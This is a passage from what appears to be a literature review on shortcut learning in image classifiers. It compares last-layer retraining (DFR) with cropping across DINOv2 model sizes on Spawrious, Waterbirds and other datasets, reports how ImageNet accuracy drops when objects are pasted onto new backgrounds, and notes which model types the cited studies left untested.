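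They compared this with DFR on DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels, using models with 21 million, 86 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Spawrious is a dataset of photo-realistic images whose backgrounds are correlated with the classes, either one to one or many to many. The table gives worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy for the animals dataset, whose test images show surroundings that never appear in training.

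| Method | Model size | Spawrious, one to one | Spawrious, many to many | Waterbirds | Cats and dogs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 21M | 71.7 | 25.0 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary last layer | 1.1B | 77.7 | 52.4 | 92.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| DFR | 21M | 74.9 | 49.9 | 90.4 | 54.5 | 72.0 |
| DFR | 86M | 84.5 | 69.7 | 94.0 | 65.9 | 73.5 |
| DFR | 1.1B | 89.9 | 73.9 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
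| Crops | 21M and 1.1B | 79.9 | 64.6 | 95.3 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| Crops and DFR | 21M | 88.8 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |

With the largest model, DFR does better than cropping on four of the five datasets, so a last layer can largely ignore a shortcut that is present in the representation. This result doesn't support the strongest form of the objection, although DFR has the advantage of group labels, which cropping doesn't need. With the smallest model, adding crops to DFR improves every result, including a 14-point gain on the one-to-one version of Spawrious. Removing the shortcut from the input and correcting the last layer seem to complement each other. However, cropping only works when the core feature is the main object and the shortcut is elsewhere in the picture. Rammohan and colleagues name CelebA as a case where cropping fails without extra training.

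Using a larger pretrained model can help as much as retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, moving from the smallest to the largest model raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points without any reweighting, and DFR then adds less than 4. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of debiasing methods for models that large. But on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, DFR still adds more than 21 points to the largest model.

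Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, are less optimistic about pretrained models. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and pasted them onto backgrounds at different sizes and positions. They tested the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, the hybrid CoAtNet and the transformer ViT-Base. When the object was centred and covered a quarter of the picture, moving it from its original background to a random one lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 71.3% to 46.4%. When it covered a sixteenth, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 7.2%. Fatima and colleagues also report that existing debiasing methods do little to improve results on the worst groups when the object's size and position vary. A method that succeeds on large, centred birds may therefore do much worse on small objects near the edge.

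Qiu and colleagues tested AFR on the image networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and on the language model BERT. Rammohan and colleagues report Just Train Twice only for ResNet-50, and they tried DFR on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments used BERT and RoBERTa. None of these papers applies retraining on hard examples to a large generative language model, a chatbot that takes both text and images, or a reward model, so their results don't show whether it would work on those models.
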